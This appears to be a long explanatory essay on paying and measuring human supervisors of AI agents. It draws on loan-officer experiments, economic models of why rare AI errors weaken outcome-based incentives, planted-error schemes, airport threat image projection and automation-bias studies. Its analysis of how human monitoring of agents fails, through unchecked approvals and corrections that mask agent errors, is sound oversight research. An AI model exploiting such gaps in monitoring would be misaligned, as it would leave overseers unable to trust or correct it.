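Officers screened applications more carefully under the stronger scheme than under the baseline and were more likely to detect bad loans. Profit per approved loan rose by up to 3.5% of the median loan size, or about $220. Officers approved only slightly fewer loans, so the improvement didn't come from rejecting almost everyone. Under volume pay, they approved more loans of lower average quality, and profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the median loan size, or about $320.

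Officers paid by volume didn't approve everything, even though that would have earned them the most. Cole and colleagues attribute this to concern for their careers and reputations, which they expect to be stronger in a real bank than in an experiment. A supervisor with a volume target may likewise keep checking for reasons unrelated to the target.

Personality affected how hard officers worked to begin with, but had little effect on how they responded to the pay schemes. Choosing the right supervisors may therefore help whatever bonus they are offered. In an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), people reviewed an AI's suggestions. Those sceptical of AI were better at detecting errors, while those with favourable views of automation relied on the AI too much.

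### Pay also changes how risky a case looks

Officers also rated each applicant on 15 criteria, which gave a score from 0 to 100. The ratings didn't affect their pay, and the researchers reminded them that staff would never review the scores. Even so, officers on volume pay rated applicants up to 0.3 standard deviations more favourably, whether the loans were good or bad. A bank that relied on these scores could think its loans had become safer when they had become worse.

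The officers may have wanted their ratings to match their decisions, or may have persuaded themselves that the loans were safe. Either would be a problem for a company that asks supervisors to mark an agent's actions as low or high risk and audits only the high-risk ones. Supervisors with a volume target might mark more actions as low risk, and the audit would miss some of those that most needed a second look. Auditing some actions at random would avoid relying on the supervisors' own ratings.

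### Rewards that arrive three months later

An employer often learns that an approval was wrong long after the supervisor made it. Cole and colleagues studied the effect of delay by paying some loan officers three months after the session instead of immediately. Screening effort fell by 5% to 14%, and the quality of approved loans fell by less. The delay also reduced the harm done by volume pay, presumably because a delayed bonus is a weaker incentive whatever it rewards.

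So a delayed reward for good decisions can still be worth paying, though it may need to be larger. The researchers also gave some officers 200 rupees in advance, which they could lose by approving bad loans. These officers screened more carefully and became more conservative, but profits rose only moderately. For supervisors of AI agents, a similar penalty might lead to more false rejections, because people rarely complain when an action that would have been fine is blocked.

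The loan officers, like people who approve an AI agent's proposals, relied on information they hadn't gathered themselves. Sales agents had collected it, and the officers decided from the file without meeting the applicant. The officers were experienced professionals, so the results don't depend on students learning an unfamiliar task.

But the officers saw no AI recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether pay for results would overcome automation bias, which Jain and colleagues' bonus failed to do. Bad loans also made up at least one in six applications, so an officer who read carefully would find one fairly often. The officers had only one job, so the experiment also can't show whether a bonus for catching errors would make supervisors neglect their other work.

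The bank could also trace each bad loan to the person who approved it, usually within months, because more than 90% of defaults happened in a loan's first five months. A wrong refund by an AI agent may be just as easy to trace. But if the agent weakens a security setting, the damage may not appear for years, and by then the supervisor who approved the change may have collected the bonus and left.

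## Why do outcome metrics weaken as the AI makes fewer errors?

In Cole and colleagues' experiment, at least one loan application in six was bad, but an AI agent may get only one action in a thousand wrong. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued that as the AI improves, employers who pay for good results will find it harder to keep people checking. They called this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply because they have to spend effort on outputs that are almost always correct.

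The worry that a good AI makes people lazy predates Bastani and Cachon, who asked what it would cost to keep people motivated. According to Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, the economist Susan Athey and colleagues had already studied how much authority to give an AI system, since too much can reduce people's motivation.

### How little checking changes the result

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the argument. In their model, the AI gets an output wrong with probability $p$. The supervisor chooses how much effort to put into checking, and $q$ is the chance that this effort catches an error when there is one. (This $q$ is the whole catch rate, which the previous section wrote as $H$.) The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the supervisor misses it, so the share of correct outputs is

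$$1 - p(1-q).$$

When $p$ is small, this share is close to 1 whatever the supervisor does.

Suppose that checking an output costs the supervisor 50 cents in time and tedium and catches 80% of errors. The employer pays a reward $R$ for each correct output. If an output has probability $p$ of being wrong, checking raises the chance of earning the reward by $0.8p$, so a supervisor who cares only about money will check if $R \times 0.8p$ is at least 50 cents.

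| AI's error rate | Correct without checking | Correct with checking | Reward needed per correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% | $6.25 |
| 1% | 99% | 99.8% | $62.50 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.98% | $625 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a supervisor who checks everything earns an average of $624.88 per output, and one who checks nothing earns $624.38. Checking adds only $0.50, so nearly all of the pay is for the AI's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar free-riding effect in a model of investment projects, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

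Many employers would reasonably give up on checking at that point. Even at 50 cents, checking would be worthwhile only if an escaped error cost more than $625. The paradox matters when errors cost much more than that, because the employer may then be better off with a worse AI.

Suppose each escaped error costs $30,000. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the employer pays about $62 per output in rewards and loses $60 to the remaining errors, for a total of $122. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, the rewards rise to about $125 and the losses fall to $30, for a total of $155. The employer would then do slightly better to drop the checking and lose $150 per output to errors, so halving the error rate raises the employer's cost from $122 to $150. If the employer could see the checking and pay 50 cents for it directly, halving the error rate would cut the employer's cost roughly in half.

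The formula also assumes that supervisors never reject correct outputs. Supervisor B in the earlier example rejected about 1% of them. At an error rate of 0.1%, B would make the right decision on about 99.0% of outputs, while someone who approved everything would be right on 99.9%. If the employer pays for correct decisions, a supervisor who checks as B does would earn less than one who approves everything, and a larger reward would widen the gap.

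### Can a cleverer bonus solve the problem?

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem is not limited to one reward scheme. For linear schemes, which pay in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least

$$\frac{C}{p},$$

where $C$ depends on the level of effort. If the AI makes half as many errors, this minimum doubles. The result also covers an employer who checks a random sample and pays for the correct outputs in it. It assumes that the supervisor is risk-neutral, meaning that a certain $10 is worth the same to them as a 10% chance of $100.

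Employers can also set a threshold for accuracy or compare one supervisor's answers with another's. Yin and colleagues' general theorem covers any scheme in which pay depends only on which outputs are correct, apart from chance, and never falls when the supervisor gets one more right. For a risk-neutral supervisor, the expected payment must be at least

$$C \log\frac{1}{p}.$$

This still grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, but much more slowly. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, $1/p$ grows a hundredfold, while $\log(1/p)$ only triples. For people who value each extra dollar less than the last, the bound grows faster.

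A practical limitation of the general proof is that it requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate, but a real employer can change the rule when the AI improves.

For example, the employer could pay nothing for individual outputs and a bonus for each flawless batch of 1,000. At an error rate of 0.1%, a supervisor who checks everything has an 82% chance of a flawless batch, compared with 37% for one who checks nothing. Checking the batch costs the supervisor $500, so a bonus of about $1,109 is enough to make checking worthwhile. The bonus costs the employer about 91 cents per output on average, instead of $625.

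The batches have to get longer as errors get rarer, though. If the error rate fell to 0.01% and the batch stayed at 1,000, the cost would rise to about $6.50 per output. A batch of 10,000 would bring it back to 91 cents. Longer batches also delay supervisors' pay. Even with 1,000 outputs, a careful supervisor has an 18% chance of doing $500 worth of work unpaid. The employer also has to know whether every output was right. The paradox is a serious problem for ordinary reward schemes, but it doesn't rule out every bonus based on accuracy.

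Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors in the queue, so that pay no longer depends on how often the AI itself makes errors.

### Why not fine people for missed errors?

These results also depend on the assumption that pay never falls below zero, which economists call limited liability. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (2026), a model of how AI affects pay and job design, makes the same assumption. Without it, the employer could pay a modest wage and fine the supervisor for each escaped error.

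At an error rate of 0.1%, a fine of $625 has the same effect as a reward of $625. A supervisor who checks nothing pays an average of 62.5 cents per output in fines. One who checks everything pays an average of 12.5 cents in fines and puts in effort worth 50 cents. The totals are equal, so any larger fine makes checking the better choice. A wage of about 63 cents per output makes up for the fines and effort, so fines are roughly a thousand times cheaper for the employer than rewards.

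Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why fines and rewards are interchangeable in this way. In their model, a person can accept the AI's answer or work out their own. They receive a reward $\gamma$ for being right and pay a penalty $\beta$ for being wrong, and working out an answer costs them effort $\lambda$. They accept the AI's answer if

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta},$$

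where $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right. Only the sum of the reward and penalty matters. If the effort costs 50 cents and the sum is $5, a rational person defers to the AI unless their own answer is more than 10 percentage points likelier to be right.

Employers can rarely impose such fines. A supervisor who reviews 500 outputs a day for 63 cents each earns about $315, so the fine equals two days' pay. Even a careful supervisor who catches 80% of errors would pay it about once every ten working days. At an error rate of 0.01%, the fine would have to be $6,250, or about 20 days' pay. Many people couldn't afford that, and many countries restrict what employers can deduct from wages. The fine would also encourage supervisors to reject anything doubtful and to keep quiet about mistakes they noticed later.

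Dismissal can act as a fine if the job is worth more to the supervisor than the next best one. Losing the job could easily cost a well-paid permanent employee more than $625, but it may cost almost nothing to a contractor who can find similar work the next day. An employer who dismissed people after one escaped error would also lose even the careful supervisor within two weeks, on average.

The supervisors in these models care only about money and effort. Real people have other reasons to check, as did the Indian loan officers who were paid by volume. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That may well be right, but it is an untested assumption in the proofs.

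### Paying where the AI is likely to be wrong

Wharton's summary also suggests that an AI with predictable weaknesses can be easier to oversee than one that is equally reliable at everything. Suppose 0.1% of an AI's outputs are wrong overall, but all the errors fall in 1% of the outputs, which the supervisor can recognise. The error rate among those outputs is 10%, so a reward of $6.25 for each correct one is enough. That averages about 6 cents per output across all outputs.

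Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, people could accept an AI's answer or choose their own. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they solved the image themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus for solving images the AI was less confident about.

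| Pay scheme | Accepted AI's answer without trying | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus where AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people rely on the AI much less, but only the targeted one raised accuracy. The overall gain was one percentage point, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Holstein and colleagues report it as statistically significant using a weighted test, but with 60 people per group, a difference that small would not be significant in an ordinary test. The larger gain on images where people tend to do better is more encouraging but not conclusive.

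People who could earn a bonus on every image often took it without contributing anything. They chose to solve the image and then submitted the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% among people without a bonus. Some of those answers would have matched the AI's anyway, but one participant admitted solving images for the bonus even when the AI was right.

The AI in this experiment was often wrong, so the results don't show that a targeted bonus would work when errors are rare. Such a bonus also depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its mistakes, because an agent that is confidently wrong would make its errors where the employer offered no bonus.

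### When better AI leads to worse work

Supervisors also have to know the AI's error rate for these rewards to work as planned. Suppose the employer pays $62.50 per correct output because the AI is wrong 1% of the time. A supervisor who thinks it is wrong only 0.5% of the time will expect each check to earn 25 cents, less than the 50 cents it costs, and will stop checking.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who can spend more effort on each project or finish more projects. A more capable AI improves the total result if the worker judges the AI accurately, and does so more slowly if the worker underrates it. If the worker overrates the AI, they reduce their effort too much, and a more capable AI can make the total result worse.

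Better AI can reduce quality even when the worker knows exactly how good it is. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show this with a model of a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI without checking, or give it to an AI and check the result. The chance of success is

$$(1-d)p_w + d\,p_a + d(1-p_a)\phi(s)p_w.$$

Here $d$ is the share of tasks the worker gives to the AI, $p_w$ and $p_a$ are the chances that the worker and the AI get a task right, and $\phi(s)$ is the chance that checking with effort $s$ catches an AI error. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand.

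The worker gains less from success and loses less from failure than the employer does, but bears the full cost of the effort. In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the worker gains 8 units from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The employer's cost from the worker's effort is 30% of the worker's own.

The table applies these numbers to a worker who does tasks correctly 75% of the time, at an effort cost of 1. This worker is so poor at spotting AI errors that checking isn't worth the effort.

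| Choice | Tasks done correctly | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | 75% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Unchecked AI that is right 65% of the time | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Unchecked AI that is right 70% of the time | 70% | 3.8 | 6.2 |

When the AI is right 65% of the time, the worker prefers to work by hand. When it improves to 70%, the worker gives it every task, the success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. If the worker believed the AI had improved when it had not, the employer's payoff would fall to 4.9.

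The switch is sudden because the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks they delegate, so they delegate either everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster as people delegate more, the switch becomes gradual, but some workers still delegate when it harms the employer. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a similar threshold of AI proficiency, above which people stop making any effort.

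Huang and colleagues also apply their model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, which cut the time taken by about a third. The AI alone matched the experts in 14. A difference of two cases is too small to show that the AI made the clinician worse, and Huang and colleagues present the example as an illustration rather than a test.

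The model fits supervisors of AI agents only partly, because many of them can't choose to do the work by hand. But they can choose how much to check, and that choice can also change abruptly. With a reward of $62.50, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 1%, even if nothing else about the job changes. Huang and colleagues find that giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success works for some workers and backfires with others. Paying for checking that the employer can observe makes more workers check.

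### How much of a good month is luck?

Rare errors also make it hard to tell a careful supervisor from a careless one. Suppose an agent makes two errors a month in each supervisor's queue. A supervisor who catches 60% of errors has a 36% chance of catching both, compared with 81% for one who catches 90%. In about 45% of months, the weaker supervisor catches at least as many errors as the better one.

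If an AI agent makes only two errors a month in each supervisor's queue, about seven of 20 supervisors who each catch 60% of errors will catch both. An employer who gives those seven a bonus and asks the others what went wrong is rewarding and criticising people for luck. If the agent made 200 errors in each queue, a supervisor who catches 60% would average 120 and one who catches 90% would average 180, so the better supervisor would almost always catch more.

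Measuring over a longer period distinguishes the weaker supervisor from the better one more reliably. At two errors a month, each supervisor faces 24 in a year. If the employer sets the standard at 19 caught errors, the weaker supervisor has about a 4% chance of meeting it and the better one about a 3% chance of falling short. But the employer has to find all 24 errors, including those the supervisor missed, and may well have replaced the agent several times during the year.

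Managers can make the problem worse by treating a bad result as proof of bad work. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of other people's medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. Although the students had all the relevant information that the decision makers had, they rated the thinking as better and the person as more competent when the result was good. Students who were asked said they shouldn't take the outcome into account, but they did.

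Suppose two supervisors approve similar refunds after doing the same checks, and one refund turns out to be fraudulent. A manager who knows this will probably judge the supervisor who approved it more harshly, although both took the same risk. If the AI gets 0.1% of its actions wrong, a supervisor who approves 1,000 actions without looking gets 999 good results on average, and managers have little reason to investigate those 999.

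One remedy is to have a reviewer judge the decision without knowing how it turned out. The reviewer would see what the supervisor saw and say whether approval was reasonable. It would also make sense to include some approvals that turned out well, because otherwise the reviewer could guess that every case had gone wrong.

### Results that arrive late or never

If an error comes to light only some of the time, the incentive to prevent it is weaker still. Let $v$ be the chance that the employer discovers an escaped error and traces it to the supervisor before paying the reward. The reward per output then has to be at least

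$$\frac{c}{p \times q \times v},$$

where $c$ is the cost of checking. With a checking cost of 50 cents, a catch rate of 80% and an error rate of 0.1%, this gives the earlier $625 if the employer discovers every escaped error in time. If it discovers one in ten, the reward has to be $6,250. Holstein and colleagues similarly warn that performance pay is harder to use when results take a long time to appear. They see more promise in fields such as medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where organisations log individual decisions and can observe the outcomes over time.

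A supervisor's decisions can also affect what they learn. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2026) models someone who supervises a machine's decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and who finds out whether the machine was right only if they choose to act. A doctor learns whether the patient has the disease by ordering the biopsy, but may not find out otherwise.

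In this model, the person may never learn whether the machine is better than they are, and so may indefinitely keep overruling it some of the time. Sometimes they wrongly conclude that the machine is better. Seeing more cases doesn't necessarily help, because the results aren't missing at random.

With AI agents, by contrast, the missing outcomes are often those of actions the supervisor blocked. A company may eventually notice the loss if a supervisor approves a payment to a fraudulent supplier, but it may never establish that a blocked payment to an honest supplier was fine. An outcome metric based on these records would count some wrongly approved payments and miss many wrongly blocked ones, so a supervisor could improve their score by blocking more payments.

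### How good checking hides the agent's errors

A supervisor's corrections can also mislead the employer about the agent. Suppose that 0.4% of the outputs that reach customers are wrong. The agent might make errors 2% of the time, with a supervisor who catches 80% of them, or it might make errors 0.4% of the time, with a supervisor who catches none. An employer that measures only the final outputs can't distinguish between these cases. If it assumes the agent is doing well and removes the supervisor, the error rate will either rise to 2% or stay at 0.4%.

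*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) uses the term "masking" for when a reviewer's corrections hide an agent's errors. In one example, an agent is right 66.7% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The final results are right 90% of the time, so the agent looks 35% more competent than it is. In simulations, a policy that used corrected results to decide how much the agent could do alone gave it 36% too much authority.

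The problem gets worse when one agent's corrected work becomes another's input. In Azevedo's simulated chain of five steps, the gap between corrected and uncorrected results grew at each step, because bad input also made the next agent less reliable. The simulations assume that reviewers always catch the same share of errors and that agents don't adapt to them, and Azevedo has not tested the results in a real company.

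Azevedo advises employers to record whether the agent's work was right both before and after correction, which is sound advice even without the simulations. Approval software already records part of this when a supervisor formally rejects an action. But a supervisor who fixes a figure and then approves the document leaves no record of the agent's mistake unless the software keeps the original version.

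Recording only the errors that supervisors catch isn't enough either. If a supervisor catches fewer errors, the agent may have improved or the supervisor may have stopped looking. To tell which, someone has to check a sample of the approved outputs carefully, and rarer errors require a larger sample.

### Where outcome metrics still work

Outcome metrics work best when errors are frequent and come to light quickly. The loan officers' task nearly met these conditions, because bad loans were common and most defaults happened early. Work by an agent that drafts code might also meet them if the agent often makes mistakes that break the program at once. The same metric would be much less useful for defects that can go unnoticed for months.

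Outcome metrics can also work well for a newly deployed agent that still makes many errors, and for tasks that an otherwise reliable agent often gets wrong. In both cases, the employer has enough errors to compare supervisors fairly and can afford to reward them for catching more.

When errors are rare, the employer can still measure results for a whole team. If 20 supervisors each face two errors a month, the team faces 40, which is enough to show a large change in its catch rate. But each person has little influence on the team's result, so a team bonus gives them even less reason to check than an individual bonus would. The team's catch rate is more useful for deciding whether supervisors need more time, better evidence or more training than for setting bonuses.

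An employer also has to revisit the metric as the agent improves. If the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the employer leaves the reward at $6.25, supervisors have reason to stop checking. Even if they stopped, the share of correct outputs would rise from 98% to 99%.

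## Can planted errors or records of checking measure attention directly?

If an AI agent makes too few errors to measure its supervisors by, their employer can add some. Yin and colleagues propose a scheme in which the employer turns a known share of the AI's outputs into errors and pays a bonus for each planted error that people correct. The employer can instead leave the outputs unchanged and record how people check them, for instance which evidence they open. Airports and data-labelling companies already use planted items, and psychologists have tested records of checking in simulators. Little of this evidence comes from supervisors of AI agents.

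### A bonus for each planted error

Suppose the employer plants an error in 2% of outputs and pays a bonus for each one caught. As in the earlier examples, checking an output costs the supervisor 50 cents in effort and catches 80% of errors. Each check then has a 1.6% chance of earning the bonus, so a bonus of $31.25 just covers the effort on average. The employer pays an average of 50 cents per output however reliable the AI is. Paying for correct outputs took a reward of $625 each when the AI was wrong 0.1% of the time.

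In Yin and colleagues' model, a supervisor chooses the level of effort $e$ at which

$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e) = c'(e).$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of outputs with a planted error, and $\mu(b)$ is what a bonus of $b$ is worth to the supervisor. $q'(e)$ is how much a little more effort raises the catch rate, and $c'(e)$ is the burden of that extra effort on the supervisor. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the employer doesn't have to change the bonus as the AI improves.

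The 50-cent figure assumes that a supervisor either checks properly or doesn't check at all. If people can choose how hard to check, the bonus has to make even the last and most tiring bit of effort worthwhile. In the simplest model, the catch rate is proportional to effort, and the supervisor's cost is proportional to the square of effort. If an 80% catch rate still costs the supervisor 50 cents, the bonus has to be $62.50 and the employer pays $1 per output, which is still far less than $625.

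Yin and colleagues prove that planted errors sustain a minimum level of effort under their assumptions. They estimated the savings by simulating people labelling data from a US election survey and a set of proteins. Their method reached a given statistical precision for about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the proteins. The simulated workers responded to bonuses as the researchers assumed, and the method still beat the alternatives when they responded only 25% to 75% as strongly. But no real person earned a bonus, so we don't know how well the method would work with people.

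The scheme also needs a change before it suits supervisors who only approve or reject. In data labelling, a worker earns the bonus by giving the right answer, but these supervisors could earn it by rejecting everything. That would catch every planted error and earn them 62.5 cents per output for no effort. A colleague who checked properly would earn 50 cents, which would only just make up for the effort of checking. The employer would have to make supervisors say what was wrong with each action they rejected, or reduce the bonus when they blocked good ones.

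### False weapons in real luggage

Many airports test their security screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors that Broadbent described in 1964.

False threats planted in X-ray images can reveal lapses that a count of bags per hour would miss. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which working screeners began to detect fewer false threats after ten minutes when their workload was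 high. Detection fell by only 2% at first, but then declined faster.

Airport screeners' scores on false threats, such as pictures of guns, are useful to an employer only if they predict how well the screeners find real threats. Researchers examined this at a European airport, using nearly 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. The scores predicted the screeners' results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

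One screener's score needed about 100 false threats to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that about 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and not chance. The threats also had to be hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. The standard formula for the reliability of a test with $n$ items is

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r_1}{1+(n-1)\,r_1},$$

where $r_1$ is the reliability of a single item. If 100 items give 0.7, then 25 items give only 0.37, and 200 give 0.82.

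If an employer planted errors in 2% of an agent's actions, a supervisor who reviews 500 actions a day would see 100 planted errors in ten working days. A supervisor who spends five minutes on each case and finishes 84 a day would need about 60 working days to see as many. These figures are rough, because agents' errors may vary in difficulty more or less than pictures of weapons do.

Difficulty also affects whether two people can be compared fairly. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large, representative library of threats and allowing for how hard each one is to see. A knife is harder to spot at an odd angle, behind other objects or in a cluttered bag. Likewise, a supervisor who misses a subtle security flaw hasn't necessarily done worse than one who catches an obvious duplicate payment.

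### Known answers in data labelling

Companies that pay people to label data for AI systems often mix in items whose correct labels the companies already know. Yin and colleagues note that companies use the results on these items to screen workers, decide how much weight to give their labels, and set bonuses or penalties.

Planted errors work badly when there is no right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies people who judge which of two AI responses is better, a question on which careful people can disagree. It proposes measuring self-consistency, or whether a person gives the same answer when the same comparison comes up twice. In its model, a careless worker chooses at random, so their two answers match only half the time.

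Self-consistency would be a poor measure for supervisors of AI agents, because a careless supervisor usually approves, and someone who approves everything is perfectly consistent. A better measure would be whether the supervisor decides differently when shown two versions of an action, one correct and one with a planted error.

Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of paying people for their measured quality. They prove that as more items are checked, pay in proportion to the score approaches the ideal faster than a bonus for passing a threshold does. The ideal is what the company could achieve if it observed quality directly. By their formulas, checking 400 items instead of 100 cuts the shortfall from this ideal to about 25% of its former size with proportional pay, but only to about 44% with a threshold. The formulas are less exact for small samples. The result is a reason to pay supervisors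 for each planted error they catch, instead of only when they catch, say, 80% of them.

Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment showed that planted errors can also expose poor checking of an AI agent's work. It didn't show how supervisors would respond to months of planted errors that affected their pay.

### Can people tell which errors are fake?

If planted errors look different from real ones, a supervisor can score well on them and still miss the agent's own mistakes. When airport screeners rated a sample of false threat images, they found visible flaws in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. Other research found flaws in about one image in six, but these had a small effect on detection compared with other factors.

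Yin and colleagues suggest planting mistakes that the AI made in the past and that someone has already found and corrected. These look realistic because the AI actually made them. But a new version of the agent may make different mistakes, and a set of known errors leaves out any kind that everyone has missed so far. A supervisor could therefore catch every planted error and still miss the most worrying real ones.

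The employer can also plant errors by altering correct outputs, which provides an almost unlimited supply but makes it harder to imitate the AI's natural mistakes. Yin and colleagues argue that an artificial error can still motivate people if finding it takes the same checking as finding a real one. For example, a proofreader has to read the whole page to find a planted misspelling, even if it looks a little odd. This seems right for planted errors as an incentive, but if they are easier to notice than real ones, the catch rate will still overstate the share of real errors that people catch.

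When a planted error is an altered number, the size of the change needs particular care. A careful reviewer may reasonably accept a tiny change, and reviewers can notice a huge one without checking anything.

People may also learn to recognise the planted errors. In Yin and colleagues' model, a supervisor's incentive to check an output that looks ordinary depends on how likely they think it is to contain a planted error. Suppose supervisors can recognise three-quarters of the planted errors at a glance. Only about 0.5% of the remaining outputs then contain one, so the bonus has to rise from $31.25 to about $123 to make checking them worthwhile. The employer also pays this larger bonus for the easily recognised errors, so the total cost rises from 50 cents to about $2.34 per output.

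If supervisors can recognise every planted error, they have no reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues simulated a milder case, in which workers thought an ordinary item was 20% less likely to be planted than the true share of planted items would suggest. Their method did somewhat worse but still beat the alternatives. An employer could look for this problem by comparing supervisors' results on old planted errors with those on new ones.

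### Time, trust and live systems

Planted errors take up time that supervisors could spend reviewing real work. If ten of a supervisor's 500 one-minute reviews in a day contain planted errors, those ten take ten minutes. Someone also has to prepare the errors. If each costs $10 to make and the employer plants them in 2% of outputs, they add an average of 20 cents per output.

The employer could plant errors in only 0.2% of outputs and raise the bonus to $312.50. Preparation would then cost 2 cents per output, and the average bonus would stay the same. But a supervisor who carefully checked 500 outputs a day would earn no bonus on about 45% of days, which few people would put up with for long.

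Planting errors can also make supervisors take real errors less seriously. If the agent is wrong 0.1% of the time and the employer plants errors in 2% of outputs, about 95% of the errors in the queue are planted. A supervisor who finds an error would usually be right to think it was a test, and might not warn anyone. The employer should therefore require the same response to every error and reveal which ones were planted only after the supervisor has responded.

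On the other hand, more errors in the queue should make people less likely to overlook the real ones. If a supervisor considers escaped errors and false rejections equally bad, the threshold $\beta$ from the earlier discussion of rare errors falls from 999 to about 47. The supervisor then needs much weaker evidence to reject an action, so they should catch more real errors but also block more good actions.

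Keeping the tests secret would defeat much of their purpose, since people can't respond to a bonus they don't know about. In Yin and colleagues' model, workers know both the share of planted errors and the size of the bonus. The researchers also call for fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy. An employer can disclose how common the tests are and how scores affect pay without revealing which errors are planted.

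A false weapon exists only in the X-ray image, so a screener who misses it hasn't let anything dangerous onto a plane. A data-labelling company can leave the planted items out of the final data. But an AI agent may carry out whatever the supervisor approves. An employer who plants a payment to the wrong supplier needs to set up and test, beforehand, software outside the agent that will block the payment even if the supervisor approves it.

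Blocking the payment may not be enough, because a second agent might see the approval and tell the supplier that the money is on its way. If the planted error replaced a real payment, someone also has to make sure the correct payment goes out on time.

For actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a live database, the employer could plant the error in a separate copy of the system or in a record that a supervisor audits after the agent has finished. In an audit, the supervisor's decision can't trigger the action, though someone still has to correct the record. An audit test would not measure how quickly a supervisor would stop an agent in the middle of a task.

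### Recording which evidence people open

Process metrics avoid some of these problems because the employer doesn't have to create any errors. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested a careful version of such a metric with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. Readings such as tank levels and gas flows stayed hidden until a student clicked on them and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer recorded everything each student opened.

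The researchers had worked out which readings a person should look at to verify each diagnosis. They calculated what share of those readings each student opened before ordering a repair. This deals with Moray's objection that nobody can call a person complacent without establishing how much they should have checked.

While the aid's diagnoses were still correct, students opened an average of about 60% of the relevant readings. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. So a good process metric may identify careless supervisors before the agent makes a serious mistake.

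The experiment also tested whether people check more after they have seen the aid fail. All the students were told that it might fail, but only half experienced two missed alarms during training. When the aid first failed to announce a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. By the second missed alarm, the difference had almost disappeared, presumably because all the students had by then experienced a failure.

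But the missed alarms in training didn't make students check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully. In an earlier experiment by the same group, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more but didn't make them watch more closely for missed alarms. An employer who plants only wrong payments may therefore teach supervisors to check payments but not to look for payments the agent failed to make.

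Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 students use the same simulator. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, the aid gave all the students a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 who had seen the early failure, 2 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others.

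Their trust in the aid gradually recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they kept checking more. Those sessions lasted only about two hours, so an employer would still need to find out how often supervisors need a reminder.

### Looking without seeing

Some people opened all the right evidence and still missed the error. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of the 42 students who worked with an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to tell that it was wrong. The readings weren't too hard to interpret, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

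In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked what the students had seen. Eleven had followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, and five of those had opened all the information needed to check it. Four of the five couldn't correctly report what the readings showed, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway, which Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias. The numbers are small, but they suggest that inattention may be more common than deference.

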